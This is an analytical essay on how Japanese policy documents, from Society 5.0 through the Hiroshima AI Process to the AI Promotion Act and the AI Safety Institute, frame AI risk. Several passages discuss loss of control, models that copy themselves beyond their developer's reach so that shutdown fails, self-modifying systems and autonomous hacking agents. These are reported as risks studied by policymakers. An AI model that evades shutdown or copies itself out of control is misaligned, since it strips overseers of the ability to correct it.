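# How the Japanese government and Japanese AI experts describe AI risk, from Society 5.0 to the AI Safety Institute

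## Society 5.0 and the first Japanese AI principles, 2016–2019

Since 2016 the Japanese government has described artificial intelligence (AI) above all as a remedy for national problems such as an ageing population and a labour shortage. In January of that year the Cabinet adopted a five-year science plan built around a vision called Society 5.0. By 2019 ministries and researchers had added principles for AI developers, a professional code of ethics and national "social principles". Japan's later diplomacy and legislation on AI draw on these ideas.

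This section examines what these texts treat as the danger of AI and what they leave out. Framing means the selection of problems, causes and remedies that a text presents when it describes AI. Existential risk means the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, which may or may not be existential.

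In June 2016 the ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 (roughly, the AI Networking Study Group), a group of experts advising Japan's communications ministry, published *ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* (2016), or "The Effects and Risks of AI Networking". Under loss of control, the group listed a self-driving car that relies on the human to step in when something fails. If the driver has lost the skill to take over, nobody controls the car. This kind of loss of control could cause fatal crashes, but it is not an existential risk. The group rated both the likelihood and the damage as medium, and proposed tests and courses to keep drivers in practice.

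### AI as the remedy

The Cabinet Office's *Society 5.0* presents the society it proposes as the fifth stage of history, after hunting (1.0), agricultural, industrial and information societies. The new society's distinguishing feature is that it joins digital and physical space. *Society 5.0 Envisioned on the Frontispiece* (2023), a short explainer from the education and science ministry (MEXT), describes how technology gathers data in the physical world and stores it in cyberspace, for instance on supercomputers. In the Cabinet Office's account, planners would then build a "digital twin", or working software copy, of every element of society, redesign businesses or cities in the copy, and carry the changes back into the physical world.

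Society 5.0 is supposed to solve the problems of a rich and ageing country. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation's *Report on The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2015), dated a month before the Cabinet's decision, lists a falling birth rate, impoverished rural economies, rising social security costs, decaying infrastructure, and scarce energy and food. Germany, the United States and China already had programmes for digital manufacturing. The Council wanted to extend beyond manufacturing to health care, transport, finance and public services. It pictured people living alongside robots and AI that fit each service to the individual user.

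The only danger the Council named in its description of this "super smart society" was cyberattack, which can do more physical damage the more tightly a country joins its digital and physical systems. Elsewhere the Council wrote that new technologies, including AI, regenerative medicine and neuroscience, will affect "human existence itself", and concluded that the relationship between science and society needed rethinking. It was referring to how people live rather than to human survival.

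In *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), James Wright objects to the whole vision of Society 5.0. He studied official documents from 2014 to 2023 and interviewed three members of the committees that drafted Japan's AI principles. He argues that the vision rests on technological determinism, the belief that technology develops and society adjusts to it. He also considers it old, because Japanese officials and companies had made similar promises about the "information society" since the end of the 1960s. In 1988 the historian Tessa Morris-Suzuki had already argued that automation was more likely to bring insecure work and surveillance. Within this vision, Wright argues, ethics enters late and mostly serves to win public acceptance. He calls this ethics-washing, the use of principles to delay regulation or real change.

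His three interviewees saw their work differently. They said the Japanese drafts had helped set the international agenda, and in particular had influenced the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in May 2019. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the drafts had no effect, but it does not address Wright's main complaint, which is about what changed inside Japanese laboratories and companies.

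### Controllability at the G7

Japan chaired the G7 in 2016, and in late April its communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, hosted the group's information-technology ministers in Takamatsu for their first meeting in 21 years. Takaichi proposed that the G7 lead international discussion of guidelines for AI research, and her Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) handed out a one-page document, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. It lists eight principles: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Controllability means control "by humans", and The Japan Times (2016) put it first when giving examples of the principles.

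The other G7 ministers agreed only to hold the discussion that Takaichi had proposed. According to Tsuchiya (2018), in slides for a United Nations forum on the information society, her proposed framework would be non-regulatory and non-binding, and the eight principles were a tentative draft. She recalled the episode a decade later in her message as prime minister to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026). At the time, she sounded hopeful about AI. In MIC's *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), she remarked that AI is said to be on course to match human intelligence some day, then turned straight to how it could contribute to prosperity.

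The principles came out of an interim report that the AI Networking Study Group had finished two weeks earlier, *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* (2016), or "The Wisdom Network Society That AI Networking Opens Up". The principles cover controllability in a single line, which the report develops into a programme of work. The group wanted an assessment of what happens when many different AIs interact on one network, when a user or an outsider modifies a system, and when a system modifies itself. The odd phrase "AI network" may partly reflect rivalry between ministries. One of Wright's interviewees said that the communications ministry stressed networks to claim AI for itself, ahead of the industry and education ministries.

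The study group then described two kinds of control. The first restricts what a system can do, by limiting its abilities and its access to networks and the outside world, or by providing an emergency stop. The second shapes the system's aims through rules, goals, procedures for value judgements and reward functions, which are the scores a learning system is trained to raise. For both kinds the study group cited *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a machine far more intelligent than people could cause human extinction. So some of the ministry's advisers knew the literature on existential risk in early 2016 and took practical ideas from it.

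The official summary included the ideas behind Bostrom's conclusion but not the conclusion itself. The ministry's policy research institute, 総務省情報通信政策研究所 (2016), published the summary under the report's own title and sorted the risks of AI into ten kinds. Under loss of control, it listed two cases. The first is a system that runs wild, and the second is the birth of superintelligence or the arrival of the "singularity", the point at which machines start to improve themselves at an accelerating rate. The entry states that either could make human control difficult or impossible, but does not cover what might happen to people afterwards.

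The institute also treated loss of control as a distant risk. It divided the spread of AI into four stages, from single systems that assist people to a society in which people and AI networks coexist. It placed hacking, accidents, crime and invasions of privacy in the first stage and loss of control in the last. The study group classed loss of control as an "uncertain risk", meaning that nobody can calculate its probability and scale, and recommended preparing for several scenarios. It did have a figure for the benefits. From interviews with experts in each industry, the group's contractor estimated that AI and related technologies would add ¥121 trillion to Japan's yearly output by 2045, though individual answers implied figures from ¥44 trillion to ¥188 trillion. With a range that wide, the estimate was hardly more reliable than a guess about loss of control would have been.

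The group addressed the fear that machines will outthink people, take their jobs and rule them. It replied that people still design AI and make the rules. This reply is weak because the people who write the rules at the start may not be able to enforce them on a system that can alter itself, and self-alteration is one of the cases the same experts wanted assessed.

By June the study group had changed its mind about when loss of control could occur. After working through concrete cases with robots, it found that loss of control could appear much earlier on a small, local scale, as with the self-driving car or a robot whose built-in software an attacker has hijacked. It called for a prompt response.

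A successor panel at the ministry, the Conference toward AI Network Society, turned the eight principles into nine in its draft AI R&D Guidelines of 2017 and kept controllability among them. The panel put the word "NOT" in capitals when it explained that nobody should treat the guidelines as a step towards regulation. One of the drafters told Wright that computer scientists in the group argued that humans would not be able to control AI in the future, while legal scholars insisted that they must, so the drafters looked for language abstract enough for everyone to accept.

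This is one anonymous recollection, given in 2021, with no indication of how many of the scientists thought so or how far ahead they were looking. On this account, although "controllability" looks like a shared aim in the principles, there was disagreement about whether it was achievable at all.

### The researchers' code and its last article

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the country's main academic society for AI, was writing its own code of ethics in the same months. Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired JSAI's ethics committee, and Arisa Ema, who had pushed for the committee's creation, were also members of the ministry's study group.

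According to Wright, JSAI set up its ethics committee in 2014 in response to criticism of a cover of its journal. The journal had held a competition for a cover design and chosen a drawing of a robot maid, a young woman with a broom in one hand and a book in the other. Critics in Japan and elsewhere found it plainly sexist. Ema, a JSAI member who studies science and technology as social activities, then persuaded the society to form the committee, which included a journalist and a science fiction novelist as well as researchers.

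The committee showed members a ten-point draft in June 2016, gathered comments, and cut it to nine articles, which JSAI's board approved in 2017. Matsuo (2017) announced the finished code without mentioning the cover. He wrote of a duty to lead public discussion and of learning from the public, and he approvingly quoted a professor who thought that people needed to hear that AI researchers "are not mad scientists". He also said that JSAI had no immediate plan to check papers or projects against the code.

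Eight of the nine articles of JSAI's *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017) set rules for people. Members must contribute to humanity, obey the law, respect privacy, be fair, act with integrity and keep up a dialogue with society. The preamble attributes harm to people's "abuse or misuse" of AI. Two articles go further. Article 5 has members acknowledge "their responsibility in keeping AI under control", and Article 7 requires them to test the effects of what they build and to warn all of society if they find a potential danger. Neither article specifies how large the danger might be.

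Article 9 requires AI to follow the same policies as JSAI's members "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society".

This may suggest that Japanese researchers are at ease with machines as social partners. Matsuo gives that reading some support when he points to Astro Boy and Doraemon, the friendly robots of two popular comics, and says he thinks many people in Japan can easily imagine AI as a member of society. Wright also sees in the article a belief that the line between humans and AI is porous, though he notes that scholars disagree on whether this belief sets Japan apart. Besides Japanese culture, Matsuo cited Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the debate in the European Union about legal personhood for robots.

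The ministry's experts were more worried about this prospect. In June 2016, two weeks after JSAI showed its draft, the study group published a set of scenarios, including one in which "stray robots", abandoned by their owners, band together and demand political rights. The group thought this unlikely but rated the potential damage as large. It suggested measures such as registering robots and restricting in advance the development of AI that might rebel. Matsuo and Ema were both in the group, so it is hard to treat Article 9 as the settled view of a community that welcomes robots as neighbours.

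The article can also be read more sternly, as an early demand that AI be made to hold human values. The wording favours this reading, because membership is conditional and the AI itself has to meet the condition. On a literal reading, an AI that obeyed the other eight articles would itself take on Article 5's responsibility for keeping AI under control and Article 7's duty to warn the public. Similar ideas were circulating in the ministry, where the study group had listed "machine ethics", the building of moral rules into AI, as a research subject.

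But JSAI did not explain how an AI could comply with Article 9 or how anyone could check that it had, as a demand would require. Matsuo asked what it would mean for an AI to comply, and described the article as a way to start that discussion. His explanation deserves more weight than either interpretation because he chaired the committee that wrote the text. Article 9 shows that by early 2017 leading Japanese researchers were publicly asking on what terms machines might enter society, but it is only slight evidence of affection for robots or worry about unaligned ones.

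### The Social Principles of 2019

In 2018 the work on principles moved from the ministries to the Cabinet Office. In March 2019 the Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI published *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*. "Human-centric" is the official term for the idea that AI should serve human dignity and remain under human responsibility. Matsuo and Ema also sat on this council.

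The opening sentence refers to challenges that "endanger the survival of humankind". The Council gives environmental problems, economic disparity and the depletion of resources as examples, and presents AI as a key technology for rescuing society from them. So a Japanese AI document of this period does use the language of human survival, but for problems that AI is meant to help solve.

The Council saw different risks in AI itself. People might depend on it too much, or use it to manipulate one another's decisions. Biased data might lead to unfair treatment, whether the bias is statistical, caused by social conditions or malicious. Systems might work out a person's politics or tastes from records of behaviour. They might also fail when something rare happens or when someone attacks them, so the Council warned against relying on only one or a few types of AI. It also worried that a dominant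 country or company could gather data unfairly and that wealth and influence could become concentrated.

Almost all of this could have happened with systems already in use in 2019, which is evidence against Wright's claim that Japanese officials place the harms of AI in the future. His charge of determinism is better supported. The Council insisted that people must decide what they use AI for, but it also asked Japan to become an "AI-Ready Society", which it defined as "a society adapted to the use of AI".

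The Council's seven principles, the most senior Japanese statement on AI up to that time, included none about keeping the technology under control. They covered human-centricity, education, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness with accountability and transparency, and innovation. Controllability had been one of the eight G7 principles and one of the ministry's nine. In the ministry's companion guidelines for AI users, finalized in 2019, the closest principle is "proper utilization", with human intervention where appropriate. When the Council wrote about control, it meant a society using AI to control human behaviour in the pursuit of efficiency. It probably omitted controllability partly because it was addressing legislators and the public, and left developers to draw up their own principles.

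The Council also considered a ban on military AI. One member told Wright of a proposal for a "uniquely Japanese" principle, modelled on the article of Japan's constitution that renounces war. The principle would have ruled out uses such as autonomous weapons. The other members hesitated to put anything so political into an official document, and the Council dropped the idea to keep the principles acceptable abroad.

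## The Hiroshima AI Process and the AI Safety Institute, from 2023

In 2016 the other G7 ministers had promised Takaichi only a discussion. By 2023, when Japan again chaired the group, generative AI, which produces text and images on request, was spreading fast, and the members were ready to agree on a joint document. At the Hiroshima summit in May, the leaders told their ministers to examine the technology's opportunities and risks, an effort that became the Hiroshima AI Process. On 30 October the G7 leaders welcomed two documents for developers of the most advanced systems: a set of guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct.

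The ministers completed a "comprehensive policy framework" on 1 December, and the leaders endorsed it five days later. According to slides from the communications ministry, it has four parts: an OECD report on generative AI, guiding principles for everyone involved with AI, the code of conduct, and joint projects such as research on countering disinformation. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) explains that the principles for everyone repeat the eleven for developers and add a twelfth, on digital literacy and sharing information about risks. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa call the framework the first policy package of its kind from the G7's leaders. All of it is soft law, meaning guidelines and voluntary commitments without legal penalties.

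### The risks in the code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* consists of eleven actions. The first is to find, evaluate and reduce risks before and after a system's release. Developers should use outside testers as well as their own, and methods such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The code then lists seven kinds of risk that deserve attention "as appropriate".

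The list begins with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because an advanced model could make it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use them. Hacking is second, with the caveat that defenders may want the same abilities. Third are dangers to health and safety, for instance from a system that can control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure. The list also includes models that copy themselves or train other models; bias and breaches of privacy law; and threats to democracy, such as disinformation. The last entry is a chain reaction whose damage might spread across a whole city, sector or community.

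Of these risks, self-copying comes closest to loss of control. If a model can copy itself onto computers that its developer does not run, switching off the original no longer stops it. But the G7 did not explain why self-copying concerned it, and a company that deliberately runs many copies of a model, or uses one model to train another, has not lost control. Weapons and hacking are misuse, since a person still directs the AI. Interference with a power grid could be misuse or loss of control, depending on whether anyone ordered it. The code does not use the phrase "loss of control" or mention extinction.

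At the time, Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* read too much into the entries on weapons and self-copying when it took them as a "tacit endorsement" of the view that AI may threaten humanity as nuclear war does. The largest harm the G7 named falls short of that, and the code does not connect self-copying to anything larger. The communications ministry's 2016 summary had a similar gap. Still, seven governments and the European Union negotiated the code, so its wording is weak evidence of what Japanese officials in particular believed.

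The G7 also told developers in the code not to build or release systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". It did not define "substantial" or say who decides, so it is unclear how strict the rule is. In the ninth action, the G7 asked developers to prioritize AI that helps with the climate crisis, global health and education, goals that would have been familiar to Japanese readers of the Society 5.0 documents.

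### Reporting without enforcement

The G7 asked the OECD to design a way for companies to report how they follow the code. After a trial with 20 organisations, the OECD opened the reporting framework in February 2025. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied the first round in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* ("HAIP" is short for Hiroshima AI Process). Companies answered 39 questions under seven headings: how they identify risks, how they manage them and secure their systems, what they publish, how they govern themselves and handle incidents, how they label AI-generated content, what safety research they fund, and how they serve wider human interests.

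The 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues examined ranged from 9 to 60 pages and differed in scope. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed those with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Several organisations answered "not applicable" to some questions. A reader comparing two companies would often have been unable to tell which one tests more thoroughly for biological misuse.

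The OECD revised the questionnaire in May 2026. It added tick-boxes to some questions, separated the roles of model developers, application developers and users of AI, and made reporting easier for small firms. More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version, according to the OECD (2026).

By 19 November the OECD had published 35 reports in 2026, compared with 25 in 2025. Eight of the 35 came from Japan, including those of NEC, Fujitsu, NTT and Rakuten. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years. A preparatory school in South Korea also reported in both years, which suggests that the OECD interprets "advanced AI" broadly. There are no reports from Meta or any Chinese developer. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank, which were among those that pledged, had not yet filed new reports. The OECD accepts reports at any time.

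The revised questions also cover agentic AI, which pursues a goal by planning, acting and checking its own results with little human direction. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* analysed 31 of the new reports and found that 26 of the organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 described specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight considered the tools, data, memory and connected systems available to the model as well as the model itself. This is a serious gap, because the damage an agent can do depends largely on what it has access to.

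Nobody verifies these answers, including the OECD, which publishes each report without reviewing its content and warns that taking part does not certify compliance with the code.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit that supports the process as a partner, argued in a June 2025 statement to the G7 that voluntary commitments cannot give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. In the statement, which CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* reproduces in part, it asked for enforceable laws, including a duty to terminate AI systems that evade human control. This request addresses loss of control far more directly than anything in the code.

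The code gives CAIDP some support, because the G7 asked companies to act "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches" and so presented the voluntary actions as a start.

Supporters of a voluntary system argue that more organisations will join if it is flexible and carries no penalty. Bogen and colleagues found that writing a report can lead a small firm to improve its risk management and a large one to coordinate its departments. Companies can also learn from one another's reports, and business customers can use them when choosing a supplier. Salesforce, an American software company, goes further and presents reporting as a commercial asset in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. Earlier studies drew mostly on organisations that had chosen to take part, which would tend to make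 the findings more favourable. Bogen and colleagues also surveyed outsiders and still judged the framework worth keeping, but they recommended stronger verification and a clearer audience.

For everyday problems such as poor documentation, wide participation probably does more good than a strict rule that few follow. It helps less with the gravest risks the code covers, because a single careless developer could release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and that developer is free not to report.

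### The Friends Group

In May 2024 Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which is open to countries inside and outside the G7. By March 2026 it had 66 member countries and regions, along with 38 partner companies and organisations. Membership is voluntary, and joining requires only support for the "spirit" of the process.

The group held its second in-person meeting in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) records 34 participating members, nine of which sent someone of ministerial rank. The aim was "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". "Trustworthy AI" is the Japanese government's usual phrase for AI that is safe and reliable enough for wide use, a quality the government also presents as a competitive strength.

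The meeting produced an Action Plan with two headings, governance and "social deployment". The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) lists workshops on the reporting framework, comparisons between national rules, an AI academy run by the World Bank and the communications ministry, and training for students in poorer countries. Some entries describe work that was already under way, such as Autodesk's free software for students and educators. Only one of the 20 contributions described in the annex explicitly concerns large-scale risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. SaferAI, a European non-profit, promised a workshop on how to model those risks.

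This balance makes sense for a group whose members mostly do not build frontier models and want to use AI safely. Because of it, the growth from seven countries to 66 is weak evidence of agreement on severe risks. The G7 itself has returned to that subject. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that the G7's digital ministers discussed frontier AI at an online meeting on 20 October 2026, and that the chair's statement included a high-level expert group as an option.

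### A small institute with many ministries

The Japanese government founded the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024, two months after the G7 leaders endorsed the framework. The institute describes its founding as a step that followed the Hiroshima AI Process (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). The institute's secretariat sits within the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the industry ministry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, along with five public organisations, four of them research institutes. The executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer at the insurance company Sompo Holdings.

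J-AISI has three roles. It helps the government by studying AI safety, examining evaluation methods and drafting standards. It also acts as a national hub where companies, universities and public institutes share what they know, and works with its foreign counterparts towards an international consensus. None of these roles includes the power to demand access to a company's model or block its release.

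The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) puts its staff at about 30, including part-timers, compared with about 200 at the British institute and 60 at the American one. The report gives no budget. It says J-AISI struggles to grow because AI specialists are scarce and civil service rules limit what it can offer them. It also describes J-AISI as a "virtual organization" that finds it hard to respond quickly because its member bodies have different rules for handling information and several layers of management. The government's basic plan of December 2025 promised to roughly double the staff.

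The British government put its institute inside a ministry so that one body could make both policy and technical decisions. In Japan, the Cabinet Office and the ministries set policy and direct J-AISI, which investigates evaluation methods and standards. J-AISI noted that the British and American institutes already evaluate models with private companies, and that Japan "needs to explore" such cooperation. J-AISI signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025, but five months later it was still planning its in-house capacity for outside evaluation of AI.

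J-AISI's international work is further along. It belongs to a network of ten institutes and governments that first met in November 2024 and has run joint tests, including one on how to evaluate models across languages. J-AISI has also taken part in red-teaming exercises in Singapore. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, changing it from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

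Japanese institutes have something distinctive to offer on language. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership* (2025) describes a set of 1,800 questions and answers from the National Institute of Informatics, all written by people. One question asks for methods of torture, and the reference answer is a refusal. Others cover Japanese problems such as the "ore-ore" scam, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. The informatics institute also had three experienced evaluators judge each answer that 12 AI systems gave to 183 of the questions, to see where human and automatic ratings differ. These tests measure what a model tells a user, but not what an agent does when it works unsupervised.

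### Ten perspectives on safety

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) published its main technical document, the *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*, in 2024 and revised it in March 2025. The guide is for companies that develop or provide systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. J-AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) sets out the guide's ten perspectives and the desired state for each.

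| Perspective | Desired state |
|---|---|
| Control of toxic output | The system can hold back harmful information, for example about terrorism or crime, and offensive language |
| Misinformation, disinformation and manipulation | A fact-checking mechanism is in place, and outputs do not easily manipulate users |
| Fairness and inclusion | Outputs are free of harmful bias and easy for all users to understand |
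| High-risk and unintended use | People's safety and rights remain secure in high-risk uses, and unintended uses cause no significant harm |
| Privacy protection | The system protects data according to its sensitivity |
| Security | Attackers cannot make the system leak secrets, alter it or shut it down |
| Explainability | People can confirm the grounds for an output, as far as is technically reasonable |
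| Robustness | Outputs stay stable when inputs are hostile, garbled or mistaken |
| Data quality | Data is in an appropriate state, with a properly managed history |
| Verifiability | Testers can check the system at every stage from training to use |

Several of these overlap with the G7's list. A test for toxic output could catch a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, and the entry on manipulation protects people's ability to decide for themselves. But none of the ten covers models that copy themselves or train other models, although the G7 had included both risks in the code before J-AISI existed.

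The difference in outlook is clearest in the security entry, which covers the risk that an attacker might shut the system down. This is a normal worry in cybersecurity, where a hospital or bank needs its systems to keep running. Researchers who study loss of control worry instead that operators might be unable to shut a system down when they want to. A system could satisfy all ten stated goals without anyone having tested whether its operators can shut it down.

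In September 2025 J-AISI released free software that helps companies run tests based on the guide. It then formed a task force with around ten companies, including NTT, NEC, Fujitsu and Microsoft, to improve the software. The task force's April 2026 summary opens with a diagram of two bad outcomes: "unsafe AI", which harms users and society and damages its makers' reputation, and "safe but inconvenient AI", which drives users away and costs so much that the business stops being viable. Balanced evaluation is meant to avoid both and lead to AI that is "safe, trustworthy, and widely adopted".

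The summary puts harm to society and harm to a company's reputation under one heading, and presents lost customers and higher costs as the opposite danger. Under this framing, a company can err equally in either direction and should therefore aim for the middle. The summary also recommends designing AI safety "as an accelerator" of AI use and warns that too much emphasis on safety could hinder useful innovation.

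The task force had practical reasons for this approach. Its members told one another that the return on safety spending is hard to calculate, so it is hard to get a budget, and a free testing tool protects nobody if companies find it too burdensome to use. Balancing safety against convenience is sensible for a customer-service chatbot, but the diagram works less well for irreversible harms. A company can fix an inconvenient product in its next version, but it may not be able to recall a model that has spread beyond its control.

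J-AISI's definition of AI safety is similarly broad and close to everyday use. Its status report follows the human-centric approach of the 2019 Social Principles and describes a state in which safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency reduce the "societal risks" of using AI, including physical, psychological and economic risks. Physical risk could in principle cover a catastrophe, but J-AISI does not discuss one.

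One line of the report's plans is about frontier models. J-AISI intends to build an environment for third-party evaluation that will lead to the evaluation of "frontier AI abuse". "Abuse" suggests misuse by people, but the word is a translation, so it is weak evidence of what J-AISI meant. On autonomy, J-AISI wrote that AI agents and AI in robots may bring new safety challenges and may change how it evaluates systems. It did not say what those challenges might be, and the phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the report.

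J-AISI worried about its own ability to keep up with AI. From an OECD list of ten possible future risks, it singled out the risk that institutions will fall behind the technology they are meant to govern. The government widened J-AISI's mandate in July 2026.

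## The AI law, the two basic plans and the risk of losing control, 2025–2026

J-AISI received its new mandate in Japan's second national AI plan, which the Cabinet adopted on 14 July 2026, less than seven months after the first. Both plans are based on a law that parliament passed on 28 May 2025, which commentators usually call the AI Promotion Act. Official English translations often shorten this to the "AI Act", which is also the usual name of the European Union's law.

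### The AI Promotion Act

According to the OECD, the law responds to Japan's slow development and use of AI and to public worry about the risks. Most of the text addresses the first problem. In the government's English translation (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025), Article 1 gives the law's purpose as improving citizens' lives and developing the economy. Under Article 3, Japan should also keep the ability to develop AI itself and make its AI industry more competitive, partly for national security.

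Article 3 also states that developing or using AI "for wrong purposes or in inappropriate methods" may lead to crime, leaks of personal information or copyright infringement. As in the preamble to JSAI's 2017 code, the harm comes from what people do with AI. "Inappropriate methods" could perhaps cover a company that carelessly builds a system it cannot stop, but none of the examples suggest that reading.

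Under the law, universities and research institutes are to "endeavor" to develop AI, spread their results and train specialists. Citizens are to take an interest in the technology. Businesses are to endeavor to use AI actively, and they "must cooperate" with government measures. This duty to cooperate, in Article 7, is the firmest the law places on a company. The government has to write guidelines that follow international norms, which it did on 19 December 2025, and draw up a basic plan. A new headquarters, made up of the prime minister and the whole Cabinet, coordinates the work.

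Under its Article 16 power to investigate, the government collects information about AI in Japan and abroad, analyses cases in which misuse has infringed people's rights, and considers how to respond. It can then give guidance and advice to the company or laboratory concerned, or take "other necessary measures". The headquarters may also ask outsiders for help when it finds this "particularly necessary". A company that refused would arguably breach its duty to cooperate, but the law contains no fines or other penalties, and no article lets officials search a company's premises or order it to withdraw a model.

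The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes the Act as "innovation-first" and as a significant move away from soft law. The move is significant for the government, which now has a statutory headquarters and a duty to plan, but for companies that build AI, the Act differs little in practice from the earlier voluntary guidelines.

Japan does use penalties for narrower harms. A 2026 amendment to the privacy law lets organisations share personal data without consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development or other statistical work, and it penalises those who break the conditions. Penalties work for harms that lawmakers can describe in advance, but they are harder to apply to failures that nobody has seen yet, for which the government offers only advice.

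### The first plan and the fear of falling behind

The Cabinet adopted the first plan, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), on 23 December 2025. Four days earlier, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the headquarters that "AI will dictate our national power", according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*.

The plan opens with a warning that people in Japan do not yet use AI much in daily life or at work, and that investment lags behind the major economies and even some smaller ones, by a margin that grows each year. The government wanted to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", starting by getting people to use AI. Use produces data and reveals problems, developers build better AI to solve them, and better AI attracts more users. The plan presents AI as a possible remedy for population decline, weak domestic investment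 and stagnant wages, much as the Society 5.0 documents had done a decade earlier.

In this argument, risk is an obstacle to use. The government acknowledged that the dangers "understandably cause public anxiety", and it wanted to identify them quickly to "dispel" that anxiety and encourage people to try AI. This aim is not dishonest, since a system that really is safe will also be easier to trust. But it directs attention to risks that put users off, and gives the government less reason to look for dangers that most users never think about, since those would do little to slow the spread of AI.

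### Why the Cabinet rewrote it

The government had meant to revise the plan about once a year. It published a new draft on 19 June 2026, after Claude Mythos, a model developed by the American AI company Anthropic, caused alarm that spring. Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the model can find and exploit thousands of previously unknown software flaws with little human guidance when directed to.

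On 12 May, Takaichi told ministers to act as soon as possible because of fears that attackers would use Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures* (2026). Two days later, she received proposals from her party's cybersecurity chief and called the search for weak points a "race against time", according to Jiji Press' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"* (2026).

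The final text, the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), refers to "highly capable frontier AI" without naming Mythos. It gives most space to the other reason for the revision, agentic AI. The government describes AI as changing from a tool that helps people draft documents into one that can make and carry out decisions for a whole organisation. The Cabinet approved the plan on 14 July, the date given on the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026). MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) reported the approval the same day.

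Both plans sort the risks of AI into technical, social and national security risks. The examples changed a good deal in those months.

| Class of risk | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Misjudgements, false statements that a model presents as fact, inappropriate outputs | Large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions |
| Social | Discrimination, criminal use, excessive dependence, breaches of privacy and intellectual property, environmental burdens, disinformation | Unclear responsibility when something goes wrong, effects on employment; also misuse of people's faces and voices, harm to human relationships, excessive dependence |
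| National security | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks in which an AI agent finds the weak points, plans the attack, carries it out and revises it |

The technical risks grew the most. Unlike a chatbot's mistake, which misleads the person who reads it, an agent's mistake can become another agent's instruction. If a purchasing agent misreads an order, the agents that handle stock and payments may act on the error before anyone notices. The communications ministry's experts had asked in 2016 for research on many AIs interacting on one network, which was then largely hypothetical.

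The aim of the plan hardly changed. Japan still wants to be the most AI-friendly country, and the drafters complain that the gap with faster-growing countries had widened by 2025. 180,000 government employees now have access to GENAI, a generative AI system. The drafters also see frontier AI as part of the defence against the risks it creates. Under Project YATA-Shield, the government will use highly capable models to search its own critical systems for flaws before attackers find them. This makes sense because defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers, but it also means that more dangerous models give the government another reason to adopt AI.

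### Three responses and a larger institute

The government calls its approach "responsible agile governance". Agile governance means revising rules in repeated short cycles as the technology changes. The plan combines three kinds of response:

- Institutional responses are laws and guidelines that officials keep revising as the technology changes.
- Technical responses are standards that build "control functions" into the design of AI models, and tests of whether models meet those standards.
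- Organisational responses are steps that companies and public bodies take themselves, such as following reports of incidents, training staff and settling who is responsible for what.

Much of the technical work falls to J-AISI. It is to evaluate frontier models "proactively" to deter events that threaten national security, and to assess how good the models are at hacking. It will also collect and share information about vulnerabilities and incidents, including during a crisis, and write safety guidelines that cover agents. The government also promised a mechanism to carry J-AISI's findings into regulations and ministries' daily work. Testing the most capable models for threats to the country is much more demanding than the evaluations in the first plan, which were about AI models in general.

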